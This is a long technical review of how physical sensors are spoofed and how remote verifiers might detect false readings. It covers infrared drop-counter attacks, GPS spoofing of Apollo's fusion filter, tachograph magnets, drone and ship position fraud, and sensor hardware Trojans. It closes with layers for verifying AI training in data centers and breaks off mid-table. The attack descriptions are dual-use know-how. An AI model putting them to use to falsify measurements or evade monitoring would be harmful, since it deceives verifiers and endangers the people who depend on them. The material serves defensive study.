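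Some hospital infusion pumps count drops by shining infrared light across their path at a receiver. Each falling drop briefly dims the light. Someone who shines another infrared light at the receiver can hide real drops or add false ones.

PyCRA (physical challenge-response authentication) aims to expose the second light. Shoukry, Martin and colleagues introduced it in 2015 and extended it in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016). On a drop counter, it would work as follows:

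1. At a random moment known only to the device, the device switches its own light off.
2. The receiver keeps sampling. If the device's light was the only source, the reading falls to the level of the background noise.
3. If the reading stays higher, light is coming from somewhere else, and the device raises an alarm.
4. The device switches its light back on and resumes counting.

Real emissions take a moment to fade, so a simple threshold can miss an attack or raise a false alarm during the change. A more careful version predicts how the signal should fade and adds up the squared errors:

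*g = Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²/σ²*

Here *yᵢ* is a measured sample, *ŷᵢ* is the predicted one and *σ* is the typical size of the noise. Without an attacker, each term averages 1, so ten samples give a total of about 10. A total above 25 happens by chance about once in 200 challenges. If a false signal raises every sample by *2σ*, each term averages 5 and the total is about 50.

PyCRA can also include a *confusion phase*, in which the sensor lowers its emission almost to the noise level before switching it off. This makes it harder for an attacker to notice when the emission stops. Shoukry and colleagues demonstrated PyCRA on magnetic sensors like those that measure a car's wheel speed, and on the RFID tags used in contactless cards.

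### An attacker who reacts in time

Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) point out in *Sampling Race* that the sensor's light also reaches the attacker. An attacker who detects that this light has gone off only has to switch off the false light before the sensor takes its next sample.

In *Sampling Race*, Shin and colleagues added PyCRA's check to a medical drop counter and bypassed it completely with cheap electronics. The attacker's delay was as short as 2.8 microseconds, while the original PyCRA design sampled every 5 microseconds, so the false light could be off before the next sample. The attacker could react as soon as the sensor's light began to fade. The test based on squared errors also fails if the attacker's light fades within one sampling interval.

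The sensor would have needed about 360,000 samples a second to catch this attacker, but it would need 10 million to catch one who reacts in a tenth of a microsecond. *Lightbox* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes the sampling rates that PyCRA would need as impractically high.

Distance gives the sensor extra time, because the drop in its signal has to reach the attacker and the last of the false signal has to travel back. At one metre, the round trip takes light 6.7 nanoseconds and sound 5.8 milliseconds. To use that delay, the sensor would have to sample 172 times a second for sound and 150 million times a second for light. Random switching is therefore more promising for ultrasonic sensors than for optical ones, unless the attacker's emitter is right next to the receiver.

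Shin and colleagues concluded that no robust, general defense existed for active sensors, but their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that random pauses don't stop a nearby attacker with fast electronics. An operator can get around the pauses even more easily by opening the case and connecting to the wire that controls the light, which reveals each pause as it happens.

Lightbox, a system by Kim and colleagues, detects false signals by identifying the light source. Two LEDs of the same model have slightly different spectra because of small variations in manufacturing. Lightbox learns the spectrum of the sensor's own light and rejects anything else. It was more than 99% accurate against blinding light and against false signals from another LED or laser of the same model. It did equally well when the attacker combined a small number of light sources to imitate the real one.

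Kim and colleagues' method is useful for devices such as optical smoke detectors, which nobody can fully shield because smoke has to get in. But the receiver must measure the light's spectrum, not just its brightness. The method also assumes that the attacker can't touch the device. An operator could use a mirror to reflect the sensor's own light back to it with nearly the right spectrum.

### Auxiliary signals for passive sensors

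A thermometer emits no signal that could be switched off, and Zhang and Rasmussen's secret switching checks only the thermometer's wiring. To test whether a passive sensor is measuring the right thing, something other than the sensor has to change the quantity it measures.

In the warehouse, the cooling system could vary its output slightly in a secret random pattern, and the air temperature should follow. A thermometer with a cold pack against it would show little or none of the pattern. Wu, Pereira and colleagues (2017), in *New Directions*, describe this idea as a watermark in a physical system and credit it to Satchidanandan and Kumar.

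Wu and colleagues illustrate the statistics with a simulated wireless network. The sender mixes secret random symbols into a message, and the receiver calculates how closely the symbols that arrive match the originals. The score *ρ* approaches 1 if the relay in between passes them on faithfully and 0 if it replaces them with random ones. Between 50 and 100 symbols were enough for a decision. If the relay falsifies only some of the symbols, the score is a weighted average:

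*ρ = (N₁/N)ρ_c + (N₂/N)ρ_g*

*N₁* of the *N* symbols are genuine, with score *ρ_c*, and *N₂* are false, with score *ρ_g*. A relay that falsifies one symbol in ten therefore scores about 0.9, which makes it harder to distinguish from an honest relay on a noisy connection.

A watermark protects well against an outsider who doesn't know the pattern. But the warehouse's operator runs the cooling system and can see the pattern, even if the verifier chose it. The operator could reproduce it with a small heater beside the cold pack.

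Other auxiliary signals are already present in the surroundings. The mains supply alternates at about 50 or 60 cycles a second, but the exact frequency varies with supply and demand, in nearly the same way everywhere on the same grid. Microphones and cameras often pick up these variations as hum or flicker, so an investigator can date a recording by comparing it with a log of the grid's frequency. Wu and colleagues propose using such traces as evidence of time and place.

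The mains hum shows when a recording was made, but the sounds in it may be older. Suppose a factory operator plays an old spoken warning through a loudspeaker and records it again. The new recording contains today's hum, perhaps with traces of the old hum. If the operator removes the old hum first, only today's remains. An operator who injects a false signal electrically can copy today's hum from any wall socket and add it to the signal.

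Sensors also record things that their designers try to remove, such as camera shake. *Side Auth* (Long and Fu, 2022) used the shaking of a camera's picture to extract the movement of the person holding it. This was meant to make face recognition harder to fool with a silicone mask, because the wearer's hand trembles differently from the owner's. In a preliminary test with four people, the method reduced false acceptances by up to 87.5%, and it worked better with image stabilization off. Four people are too few to show how distinctive hand tremor is, and the method wouldn't help with a wall-mounted camera.

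A device can detect interference in its wiring by including a dummy sensor circuit, as Xiao and colleagues describe. The dummy picks up the same radio interference as the real circuit but doesn't respond to the quantity being measured. In a thermometer, a change in the dummy's output would be a sign of interference, since a cold pack wouldn't affect it.

### How many false sensors a system can tolerate

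Comparing sensors can detect a false reading, whatever its cause, as long as enough of the other sensors are correct. Control theorists have worked out how many correct sensors this requires.

Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) took up the question in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*. Part of their motivation was earlier work showing that false wheel-speed readings in anti-lock brakes could make drivers lose control. Their model of a system is

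*x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)*
*y(t) = Cx(t) + a(t)*

The *state* *x* is what the system's owner wants to know, such as the temperature of a room or the position and speed of a car. *A* describes how the state changes by itself, and *B* describes the effect of control commands *u*. The readings *y* depend on the state through *C*, and *a* is what the attacker adds to them. The attacker can add any values, but only to the same *q* sensors throughout.

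A system is *observable* if its readings over time determine its state. Shoukry and Tabuada prove that one can recover the state with any *q* sensors corrupted if and only if the system stays observable after losing any *2q* sensors.

The factor of two comes from comparing two possible explanations of the same readings. Either the true state is *x* and the attacker corrupted one set of *q* sensors, or the true state is *x′* and the attacker corrupted a different set of *q*. The two sets contain at most *2q* sensors between them, and under both explanations the remaining sensors are uncorrupted. If those sensors are enough to determine the state, *x* and *x′* must be equal. If they aren't, two different states would produce the same readings from the remaining sensors, and an attacker can falsify *q* sensors so that both states fit all the readings.

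Suppose one of two thermometers in the warehouse reads 30 °C and the other reads 20 °C. One of them is wrong, but the readings don't show which. In terms of the theorem, *q* is 1, and removing *2q* thermometers leaves none. If three thermometers read 30, 30 and 20 °C and at most one is corrupted, the temperature must be 30 °C. If two may be corrupted, 20 °C is also possible.

Detecting a contradiction takes fewer honest sensors than resolving it. If at least one thermometer is correct, any false reading will disagree with it.

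| Identical thermometers | False readings that always cause a contradiction | False readings that the others can always correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | up to 1 | 0 |
| 3 | up to 2 | up to 1 |
| 5 | up to 4 | up to 2 |

If half or more of the sensors are corrupted, no method can guarantee the right answer. Even when fewer are corrupted, having many sensors isn't enough, because they have to measure the right things. A car with one GPS receiver and two speedometers has three sensors, but the speedometers can't show where the car started. If the GPS position is always 500 metres too far north, it still matches the speedometer readings, so comparing the sensors doesn't reveal the error.

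Checking the condition can also take a lot of computation. With 20 different sensors, of which three may be corrupted, there are 38,760 ways to remove six.

*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) makes clear that the theorem guarantees exact recovery only when the honest sensors have no measurement noise. Real thermometers might each be off by half a degree, so two honest ones can differ by a degree. A comparison that allows for this difference will also accept a false reading that is slightly too low. Medicine at 20.8 °C could then appear to be within its 20 °C limit.

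### One disturbance that affects every sensor

In the theorem, *q* is the number of corrupted sensors, not the number of attackers or attacks. If three identical thermometers share a weakness, one radio transmitter may lower all their readings from 30 to 20 °C. All three then agree, and *q* is 3.

Safety engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. Suppose each thermometer has a 1% chance of being wrong at any moment, independently of the others. The chance that at least two of the three are wrong is then about 0.03%. Adding a 0.1% chance of a disturbance that affects all three raises the total to about 0.13%, most of it from the shared cause. A fourth and fifth thermometer of the same type would do little to reduce it.

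Xiao and colleagues note that redundant sensors don't protect against interference through a power line, because the signal can reach every sensor connected to it. Sensors on separate supplies would avoid this problem, but they could still share a vulnerable amplifier.

Using different models of motion sensor helps because they usually resonate at different pitches, so a single tone is unlikely to affect them all. Xiao and colleagues suggest putting several sensing elements with different natural frequencies inside one accelerometer, which would avoid redesigning a drone's circuit board and flight software to fit extra sensors. An attacker might respond by playing several tones at once.

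An operator can also make several sensors give similar misleading readings without exploiting any flaw in them. For example, placing a cold pack against each of three thermometers makes all three read low, whatever their design. To detect this, the verifier has to compare the thermometers with something other than temperature sensors, such as the cooling system's electricity use.

### The car that rejected its correct sensor

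Self-driving cars combine GPS, LiDAR and motion sensors to work out their position. Many researchers believed this *sensor fusion* would protect the cars from GPS spoofing, since GPS alone doesn't determine the position. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) tested this on the fusion software of Baidu's Apollo, which is normally accurate to about 5 centimetres.

The software uses a *Kalman filter*. It predicts the car's next position from its motion sensors, then corrects the prediction with each GPS or LiDAR reading. In one dimension, the correction is

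*new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)*, with *K = P/(P + R)*

*P* is the squared uncertainty of the prediction and *R* is that of the reading. The less certain the prediction, the further the estimate moves toward the reading. To keep out bad readings, the filter also treats a reading as an outlier if

*(reading − prediction)²/(P + R) > 3.841*

A genuine reading exceeds this limit about 5% of the time. Under both formulas, uncertainty in the prediction helps an attacker. The figures below are illustrative and assume that the filter treats GPS as accurate to 5 centimetres.

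| Uncertainty of the prediction | Largest false GPS offset that the filter accepts | Resulting error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 14 cm | 7 cm |
| 20 cm | 40 cm | 38 cm |

In the second case, the filter now assigns its estimate an uncertainty of about 5 centimetres. It accepts a correct LiDAR reading with an uncertainty of 15 centimetres only if the reading lies within 31 centimetres of the estimate. The reading lies 38 centimetres away, so the filter treats it as the outlier. GPS can then pull the estimate further and further off. Shen and colleagues call this the *take-over effect*.

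Sensor fusion limited the effect of spoofing most of the time. An attacker would have to shift the car's estimated position sideways by at least 90 centimetres to drive it off the road and by at least 2.4 metres to put it in the oncoming lane. When the researchers looked for the largest error that spoofing could cause at different points in a recorded drive, 71% of the results were below 50 centimetres. Only a few exceeded two metres, when sensor noise and errors in the algorithms had made the filter uncertain.

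In the FusionRipper attack, the attacker follows the car, tests for one of these vulnerable periods, and then increases the false GPS offset exponentially. On each of six recorded drives, with up to two minutes per attack, there was a setting that succeeded at least 97% of the time for driving off the road and at least 91.3% for entering the oncoming lane. Successful attacks took less than 35 seconds on average.

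Those rates use the best settings for each drive, which a real attacker wouldn't know in advance. When the researchers chose the settings beforehand, through trials that took at most half a day, the attack succeeded 84.2% and 80.7% of the time. Errors in the spoofed position, or the car's steering corrections, changed the success rates by less than 4%. But the researchers calculated the rates from recorded sensor data and assumed that the attacker could control the receiver's position and track the car accurately.

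The theorem explains why a single false sensor could be enough to mislead the car. GPS and LiDAR both measure the car's position, while the motion sensors only measure how it changes. Without GPS and LiDAR, the car can't determine its position, so it can detect a disagreement between them but has no guaranteed way to resolve it. Apollo's filter resolves it anyway, in favor of whichever source is closer to its current estimate.

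Shen and colleagues propose lane detection as a mitigation. A camera that finds the lane markings provides a third measurement of the car's sideways position, which makes it possible to correct one of the three. The attacker would then also need to falsify the camera's view, perhaps with projected lane lines, and make it agree with the false GPS position.

The take-over effect isn't specific to cars. Xiao and colleagues describe work by Nashimoto and others on systems that estimate tilt from a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetic compass. Falsifying the readings of one dominant sensor was enough to change the combined result.

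### Feedback control and learned perception

In a 2025 survey, Xiao and colleagues examined sensor fusion, feedback control and artificial intelligence as ways to protect a system when one of its sensors gives false readings, and found that none is a complete defense. They add that the redundant sensors used for fusion are expensive, hard to maintain and inconvenient to fit.

A machine with feedback control measures the result of its actions and corrects any error. This makes it resistant to some noise, such as fast false vibrations in a drone's gyroscope. But when a false reading gets through, the machine "corrects" an error that doesn't exist and creates a real one, as the infant incubator did. Errors also accumulate when the sensor measures a rate of change. A gyroscope that is wrong by one degree per second gives a heading that is wrong by 60 degrees after a minute.

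Feedback control is useful to a verifier mainly because it makes readings predictable. Suppose the warehouse is at 20 °C, the air outside is at 30 °C, and the indoor temperature closes 63% of the gap in ten hours when the cooling is off. After those ten hours, the warehouse should be at about 26 °C, so a signed reading of 20 °C would contradict a record showing that the cooling was off.

Xiao and colleagues cite two systems that detect attacks this way, one by Choi and others that uses a linear model and one by Quinonez and others that uses a nonlinear one. The main weakness of these systems is that every model is slightly wrong, so they have to tolerate small differences. An attacker who changes the readings slowly may stay within the tolerance while errors in the state keep growing.

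Learned perception, such as the neural networks that find pedestrians in camera pictures, offers the least protection. A network can often ignore limited noise, and an attacker may find it hard to predict how a disturbance will change the result. Voice recognition makes it harder to use recorded commands against a smart speaker. But Xiao and colleagues describe attackers who search automatically for the disturbance that the network handles worst, even without knowing how the network works. Recognizing a pedestrian in a damaged picture makes the car safer, but the network's output doesn't show that anyone damaged the picture.

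Fusion is the only one of the three that adds new measurements. Feedback control adds a prediction that a verifier can test, and perception mainly reduces the effect of some attacks.

### What a remote verifier would need to receive

A device usually runs these checks itself and sends only the result. To repeat them, the verifier would need much more data, all of it signed and accurately timestamped.

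| Check | What the verifier needs besides the signed value |
|---|---|
| Switching the emission off | Raw samples from before, during and after each pause, and the exact times of the pauses |
| Watermark | The secret pattern and a continuous series of readings |
| Mains hum | The full recording and an independent log of the grid's frequency |
| Comparing sensors | Each sensor's own readings and uncertainties, including readings that the software rejected |
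| Prediction from control | The commands sent to the machine and a tested model of how it responds |

Rejected readings are especially important to sign. If Apollo signed only its combined position, a record of the FusionRipper attack would show a position estimate with high confidence. Signing the discarded LiDAR readings as well would let the verifier see that two sensors gave conflicting positions for many seconds.

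Measurement times have to be accurate because correct measurements can appear to disagree if one is late. A car travelling at 20 metres per second moves two metres in a tenth of a second. An attacker who can delay one sensor's data can make correct measurements contradict each other, or hide a false one among apparent timing errors.

Raw data need not take up much space. A sensor that takes 200,000 two-byte samples a second produces about 35 gigabytes a day. If it pauses its emission once a second and keeps only the 100 samples around each pause, the daily total falls to 17 megabytes.

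A remote verifier can't control the pauses, because a message over the internet takes thousands of times longer than the few microseconds that matter. The device therefore has to choose the times itself. To show that nobody picked them afterwards to suit the data, the device could sign a hash of its random seed in advance and release the seed later, much as Galileo's OSNMA releases its keys after the messages they authenticate.

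The verifier also needs to know how the sensors are installed, including which of them share a power supply, a design or a room, and who can reach them. If the operator can falsify every thermometer, *q* equals the total number of thermometers, and their agreement does not show that the readings are correct. One thermometer out of the operator's reach is enough to expose a large error in the others. The verifier can establish the true temperature by comparison alone only if more than half of the thermometers, or two of the three in the warehouse, are out of the operator's reach.

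## Signed records from trucks, drones and ships whose operators want a false reading

A truck's operator can reach almost every sensor in it. European law still relies on signed records from the truck to show how long its driver has driven, and drivers were falsifying these records with magnets by 2008.

### A magnet at the gearbox

A *tachograph* records a truck's speed and its driver's hours of driving and rest, which helps to enforce limits on driving time. The European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2024) says that drivers may normally drive for nine hours a day, or ten hours twice a week, and must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours. A driver who wants to keep going, or a company that wants its load delivered, gains from a record that shows the truck standing still while it is moving.

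The Norwegian Public Roads Administration's *Digital tachographs* describes a motion sensor on the gearbox, connected by wire to a head unit near the driver. The paired devices encrypt the signals between them, and the head unit records any attempt to tamper with the cable. Each driver inserts a personal card. The data an inspector downloads come with a digital signature.

The sensor typically detects changes in a magnetic field as the teeth of a turning gear wheel pass it, and it sends a pulse for each tooth. The head unit calculates the speed as

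*v = 3600·n/k*

where *v* is in kilometres per hour, *n* is the number of pulses per second and *k* is the number of pulses per kilometre, which a workshop sets for each vehicle. If *k* is 8,000, then 178 pulses a second mean 80 km/h.

Suppose the field at the sensor swings between 10 and 30 millitesla as the teeth pass, and the sensor counts a tooth each time the field rises above 20. A magnet that adds 50 millitesla moves the range to 60–80. The field no longer crosses 20, so the pulses stop and the sensor sends an encrypted speed of zero. (The figures are illustrative.)

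Commercial Motor, a British trade magazine, warned that using a magnet to falsify tachograph readings might also disable the anti-lock brakes, apply the parking brake or halve the engine's power. Another article in the magazine partly blamed the European Commission, which had insisted on designing the new tachographs itself. The manufacturer Continental said its product followed the official specification.

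### The rules of 2012 and later

The Commission changed the specification in *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1266/2009* (2009), citing its own research centre's report on tachograph attacks. Two new requirements applied from 1 October 2012. Under the first, manufacturers had to either make the motion sensor react to a disturbing magnetic field, so that the tachograph would record a fault, or use a sensing element that was protected from magnetic fields or immune to them.

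A patent that the European Patent Office published in 2018, based on a German application from 2008, describes a sensor with a second circuit that checks whether the sensor's signal is within its normal range. In the example above, the circuit could raise an alarm at anything over 40 millitesla.

The second requirement was an independent source of motion data. If the gearbox sensor reads zero while the other source shows movement for more than one continuous minute, the tachograph records a "vehicle motion conflict". It stores when the conflict began and ended, which cards were in the slots and how many similar events happened that day. An inspector has to read the tachograph itself to see this record, because the event isn't stored on the driver's card.

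The tachograph must record a conflict between its two motion sources only when the gearbox sensor reads zero. If both sources show movement but at very different speeds, recording the conflict is optional. That is reasonable for enforcing driving hours, because a truck recorded at half its real speed is still recorded as driving. But the operator has access to both sources and may falsify them together. The regulation also let trucks keep tachographs that were installed before the change and still worked. The European Union's Regulation No 165/2014, in its 2024 version, now governs how companies build, install, use and test tachographs.

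Newer "smart" tachographs add satellite navigation.

| From | What tachographs in new vehicles must do | Fraud that this makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2012 | resist or report magnetic fields, and check an independent source of motion | stopping the pulses with a magnet |
| 15 June 2019 | receive satellite positions, and send data to officers at the roadside | showing a moving truck as parked |
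| 21 August 2023 | record border crossings, and positions at loading and unloading | hiding trips abroad |
| December 2025 | check Galileo's signed navigation messages | inventing satellite signals |

According to EU Reporter, older vehicles with a first-version smart tachograph had until 18 August 2025 to replace it. Vans over 2.5 tonnes in international transport have needed the second version since 1 July 2026.

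The roadside link, called remote early detection in EU Monitor's copy of the specifications, helps officers choose which trucks to stop. The satellite receiver calculates speed as well as position, according to a security profile from Common Criteria, an international evaluation scheme. Its speed reading can therefore be compared with the gearbox signal. The receiver may sit in a separate housing, which adds a connection to protect.

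An operator can still relay genuine satellite signals or interfere with the receiver's clock, even if the receiver checks Galileo's signatures. But the false position now has to agree with the gearbox sensor, any other source of motion data, and evidence outside the truck. If every sensor shows the truck parked all morning but its load arrives 400 km away at noon, somebody has falsified the record.

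### Fraud that remains

The European Commission's enforcement report for 2021 and 2022 counts about 3.03 million offences against the rules on driving, rest and tachographs. About 12% of these, or some 360,000, concerned the recording equipment. In the previous two years, the share was 9% of 2.25 million offences, or about 200,000.

These figures don't show that tampering increased. The category combines manipulation with misuse and ordinary faults. The total also depends on how thorough inspections are, and inspectors checked only 4.7% of working days. The number of officers trained to analyse digital tachographs fell from 20,058 to 17,081, and the number of analysis devices fell from about 13,000 to 8,336.

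Police still find manipulated equipment. Transport Online's *Poolse vrachtwagenchauffeur betrapt op manipulatie tachograaf* (2026) reports that Austrian police stopped a driver on 3 November 2026 on suspicion of manipulating his tachograph record and found 34 offences. Later that month, the Spanish Guardia Civil arrested two drivers over a tampered tachograph, according to The Leader's *Two drivers arrested over tampered tachograph on AP-7 near Cartagena* (2026).

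Other fraud doesn't involve tampering with the sensor. In October 2026, inspectors in The Hague caught a driver using someone else's card, according to Transport Online's *Ernstige tachograaffraude bij transportcontrole Den Haag* (2026). In such a case, the motion sensor can be accurate, but the signed record identifies the cardholder rather than the driver. Danish police fined another driver about €14,500 for an illegal tachograph and 16 trips without a card, according to Transport Online's *Illegale tachograaf en zestien ritten zonder chauffeurskaart kosten chauffeur 14.500 euro* (2026).

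### AliDrone's signed alibi

*AliDrone* (Liu, Hojjati and colleagues, 2018) is designed to let drone operators prove that they stayed out of restricted areas. An isolated part of the drone's processor reads the GPS receiver and signs each position with a key that the operator can't extract. After the flight, the operator gives the signed track to an auditor, such as an aviation authority. If someone reports the drone near a restricted area and the track doesn't show that it stayed out, the auditor treats this as a violation, so switching the system off doesn't help the operator.

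A drone could enter a restricted area between two readings. AliDrone rules this out with the drone's maximum speed. If the drone is at one point at time *t₁* and at another at time *t₂*, it can only have visited places where

*d₁ + d₂ ≤ v_max(t₂ − t₁)*

Here *d₁* and *d₂* are a place's distances from the two points. These places fill an ellipse. If no ellipse along the track touches a restricted area, the drone can't have entered one.

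US rules limit drones to 100 miles per hour, or about 45 metres per second. If a drone is 50 metres from the edge of a restricted area at two consecutive readings, it would have to fly at least 100 metres to reach the area and return, which takes at least 2.2 seconds at that speed. Readings less than 2.2 seconds apart therefore show that the drone did not enter the area between them. At a distance of one kilometre, the readings can be up to 44 seconds apart. AliDrone uses this calculation to sign readings only as often as necessary.

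Liu and colleagues tested AliDrone in a car. On a 12-minute drive away from an airport, it needed 14 signed positions, compared with 649 at one per second. They then drove past 94 houses, treating each as a restricted area with a radius of 20 feet. Two readings a second left 39 gaps in the alibi, three a second left nine, and AliDrone left one. That gap occurred 25 feet (7.6 metres) from a restricted area, where readings could be at most 0.34 seconds apart, but the interval was 0.4 seconds because the GPS receiver had missed an update.

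The geometry is sound, but the positions it relies on may be false. The threat model assumes that the GPS hardware works correctly and excludes GPS spoofing on the grounds that defenses exist. The researchers later concede that spoofing is even harder to prevent when the attacker owns the drone, and they suggest adding a spoofing detector that can refuse to sign. They also acknowledge that an operator could defeat the system by connecting a fake receiver and having its output signed. Building the receiver into the drone's electronics would make that harder, but the operator could still send false signals to the antenna.

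In the car test, the equipment produced valid alibis while travelling by road. An operator could therefore use an even simpler method, driving the equipment along a permitted route while the drone flew somewhere else. To prevent this, the drone would have to be unable to fly without the equipment.

### US Remote ID

The United States requires most drones to broadcast their identity and position by radio under a system called Remote ID. *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) says the message contains a serial number or session number, the positions and altitudes of the drone and its control station, the drone's velocity, the time and any emergency. The drone must broadcast from takeoff to shutdown, according to eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. According to the copy of the rule at CustomsMobile, it must be unable to take off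 if its Remote ID equipment isn't working.

The *RemoteID Final Rule* (2021) from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, dropped a proposal to send a drone's data over a network as well as broadcasting it, so somebody has to be near enough to receive the broadcast. The FAA also wanted more protection against tampering than the industry's standard offered, and Avionics News (2022) reports that the agency added a requirement to protect the message from being altered or disabled by anyone. A drone with a false GPS position would still broadcast that position.

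The same is true of proposals to authenticate the broadcasts. *TBRD* (2025) releases its keys after the messages, much as Galileo does, and cuts the time to authenticate a message from 1.2 seconds to 10 milliseconds. In a simulation with four drones, it protected them from false, replayed and relayed messages. It would stop people from impersonating someone else's drone, but it would not stop operators from falsifying their own drone's position.

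Remote ID does have one advantage over AliDrone, which is that other people can measure its radio signal. *RSS-Based Verification of Drone Remote ID Position Claims with Unknown Transmit Power* (2026) proposes comparing a drone's claimed position with the strength of the signal received. If the claimed position is 100 metres from one receiver and 200 metres from another, the first should receive four times as much power in open air, however strong the transmitter is. Equal readings would mean the position is probably false. Obstacles and antenna angle also affect signal strength, so the check detects large errors better than small ones.

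### Ships that report a simulated position

A ship's AIS transponder broadcasts the ship's position, which it usually gets from a GPS receiver over a cable. An operator who wants to hide a visit to a port under sanctions can replace the receiver with a computer that sends made-up positions, so the transponder reports that the ship is, for example, 300 km out at sea.

Signing the broadcasts would prevent another ship from using this ship's identity, but here the ship's own transponder is sending the false reports. In 2012, Liu and colleagues at Microsoft Research proposed signing a GPS receiver's settings as well as its readings, which would expose a receiver in simulated mode. It wouldn't expose a computer that had replaced the receiver unless the receiver had its own signing key.

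A sealed unit containing both the GPS receiver and the signing key would protect the cable between them. The operator could still connect a satellite signal simulator to the antenna or, if the receiver checks Galileo's signatures, relay genuine signals from elsewhere.

Shore stations can check a ship's position without relying on its equipment. If the ship claims to be 30 km from one station and 60 km from another, its broadcast should reach the first station 100 microseconds earlier. If both stations receive it at the same moment, the ship is equally far from both. The operator can't hide this by delaying the broadcast, because the delay is the same for both stations. Far from shore, a verifier could compare the reports with satellite images. The operator can switch the transponder off, so a verifier would have to treat unexplained gaps in the reports as suspicious, as AliDrone's auditor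 does.

### Cotton yarn in the air samplers of Xi'an

An operator may not need any electronics to falsify a reading. In 2016, people responsible for air quality in the Chinese city of Xi'an stuffed cotton yarn into the samplers of a monitoring station. The yarn changed what reached the sensor by obstructing the airflow, and the station reported less pollution than there was.

InforMEA, a portal for environmental law, summarizes the case. The station automatically sent its data to a national centre every hour, and access was restricted. After the station moved to a new roof in February 2016, one of the defendants kept a key and memorized the password to the monitors. Two others later deleted surveillance footage. The false readings went into the environment ministry's air quality rankings of 74 cities.

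Comparison with nearby stations exposed the fraud. On the evening of 5 March, the station's reading for coarse particles fell from 361 to 213 in three hours, while the average at nearby stations rose from 316 to 361. The next afternoon, the station's reading jumped from 188 to 426 in an hour, while readings at the other stations barely changed. Such a sudden rise would be expected if somebody had removed the yarn. The comparison worked because the yarn affected only one station and the conspirators did not control the neighbouring ones. The national centre noticed the low readings during an audit.

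In June 2017 a court sentenced five people to between 15 and 22 months in prison for disrupting a computer system. The court held that the samplers were part of that system, even though the defendants had only blocked the airflow. A Reuters report on NDTV gives the number jailed as seven, including two heads of district environmental offices, so it probably also covers a second station.

### Sensors altered before installation

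An operator who expects inspections could alter a sensor before installation. One way is to add a *hardware Trojan*, a hidden change to a circuit that does nothing until a trigger activates it. *SenTrojan* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) describes hardware Trojans in the analog part of a sensor, before the signal is digitized. Light, sound, ultrasound or radio waves activate them, so the attacker doesn't need access to the device's software.

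The researchers used two designs. One adds a small circuit that detects an unusual signal and then changes the sensor's output, for example to a fixed value. It can include an extra sensing element, so that shining a laser at a thermometer produces a low reading. The other design makes a natural weakness worse by changing existing parts or adding at most one component. In one temperature sensor, changing only the length of a wire raised the largest increase in its reading that they could cause with radio waves from 5.6 to 27.1 °C.

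The researchers report results for 14 sensors, including microphones, thermometers, light sensors and tilt sensors. (One microphone model appears twice, once with each design.) They triggered each sensor 50 times.

| | Added circuit | Altered parts |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 10 | 4 |
| Trigger worked | 82–100% of the time | 96–100% of the time |
| Similarity to an unaltered sensor in normal use | 97.8–100% | 99.1–99.8% |
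| False triggers observed | 0 | 0 |

The similarity is so high that an ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the change. Noise, drift and response time also stayed within 5% of normal. Power consumption changed by up to 16.5%, which might give an inspector a clue, but Wang and colleagues note that a microphone's power use can more than double depending on the sound it receives.

The evidence on false triggers is weaker. The longest test, on light sensors, lasted 72 hours. If false triggers happened at random, 72 hours without one would rule out only a rate above about one a day, with 95% confidence. An altered sensor in use for years might therefore trigger by accident and be discovered. Most of the altered sensors were also laboratory prototypes with extra parts on circuit boards, so the results are better evidence that alterations can evade electrical tests than that they can escape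 notice when someone opens the case. However, the circuit added to one microphone measured only about 6 by 2 millimetres.

The researchers propose several defenses:

- **Shielding** can keep the trigger signal out, unless an operator places a transmitter inside the shield.
- **Testing with unusual signals** can set off the Trojan during an inspection. It may miss one that needs a long or complicated trigger.
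- **Measuring the circuit's impedance or radio emissions** can reveal added parts. Small changes to existing parts are much harder to detect, and the impedance test needs a trusted sensor for comparison.
- **Monitoring during use** can reveal the trigger signal or a disagreement with other sensors.

### Who should build and inspect the sensors

If the operator supplies a verifier's sensors, a valid signature and an intact seal don't rule out a Trojan. The seal protects whatever was inside the sensor at the time of sealing, and the operator can trigger a Trojan later without breaking the seal. Comparing three sensors doesn't help if all three have the same Trojan.

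The verifier could build the sensors instead, but the operator might fear they contain hidden spying equipment. To avoid both problems, the two sides could agree on a published design, have an independent company build more units than they need, and let the verifier choose at random which to install and which to take apart.

Random selection offers some protection even if the operator supplies the units. Suppose the operator delivers 20 sensors, and the verifier installs one and dismantles five others. If the operator has altered only one, the verifier has a 5% chance of installing it. Altering more raises that chance but also makes discovery more likely. The operator does best by altering three, which gives about an 8% chance that the verifier installs an altered sensor and finds none among the five.

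This calculation assumes that the inspectors recognize every alteration. To spot a change as small as a longer wire, they would need exact drawings and an unaltered sensor that the operator has never handled. They would also have to control repairs and replacements, because Wang and colleagues include maintenance workers among those who could insert a Trojan.

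## Power meters and chip telemetry in AI data centers

If governments agreed to limit AI training, a data center operator could gain from a false record of what its chips had done, much as a trucking company can gain from a false record of driving hours.

*Training* adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, until it performs well. *Inference* is using the finished model, for example to answer questions. Both mostly run on the same chips, graphics processing units (GPUs). In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that the risks of advanced AI could lead even rival states to cooperate, but that states may refuse to hold back unless they can check that others are too. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how to check whether a known data center is carrying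 out a large training run. They use the size of the run as a rough proxy for the risk from the resulting model. From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order used a similar measure, requiring developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. A full version of each should be able to verify compliance without the others.

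| Layer | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Security features in AI chips | signed records of what each chip ran | existing chips may be insecure, and the verifier may not trust their maker |
| 2. Network taps | data exchanged between chips | the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| 3. Analog sensors | power use and other physical measurements | limited precision |
| 4. Whistleblower programs | reports from staff | loyal staff may keep quiet |
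| 5. Interviews | contradictions between staff accounts | staff may lie successfully |
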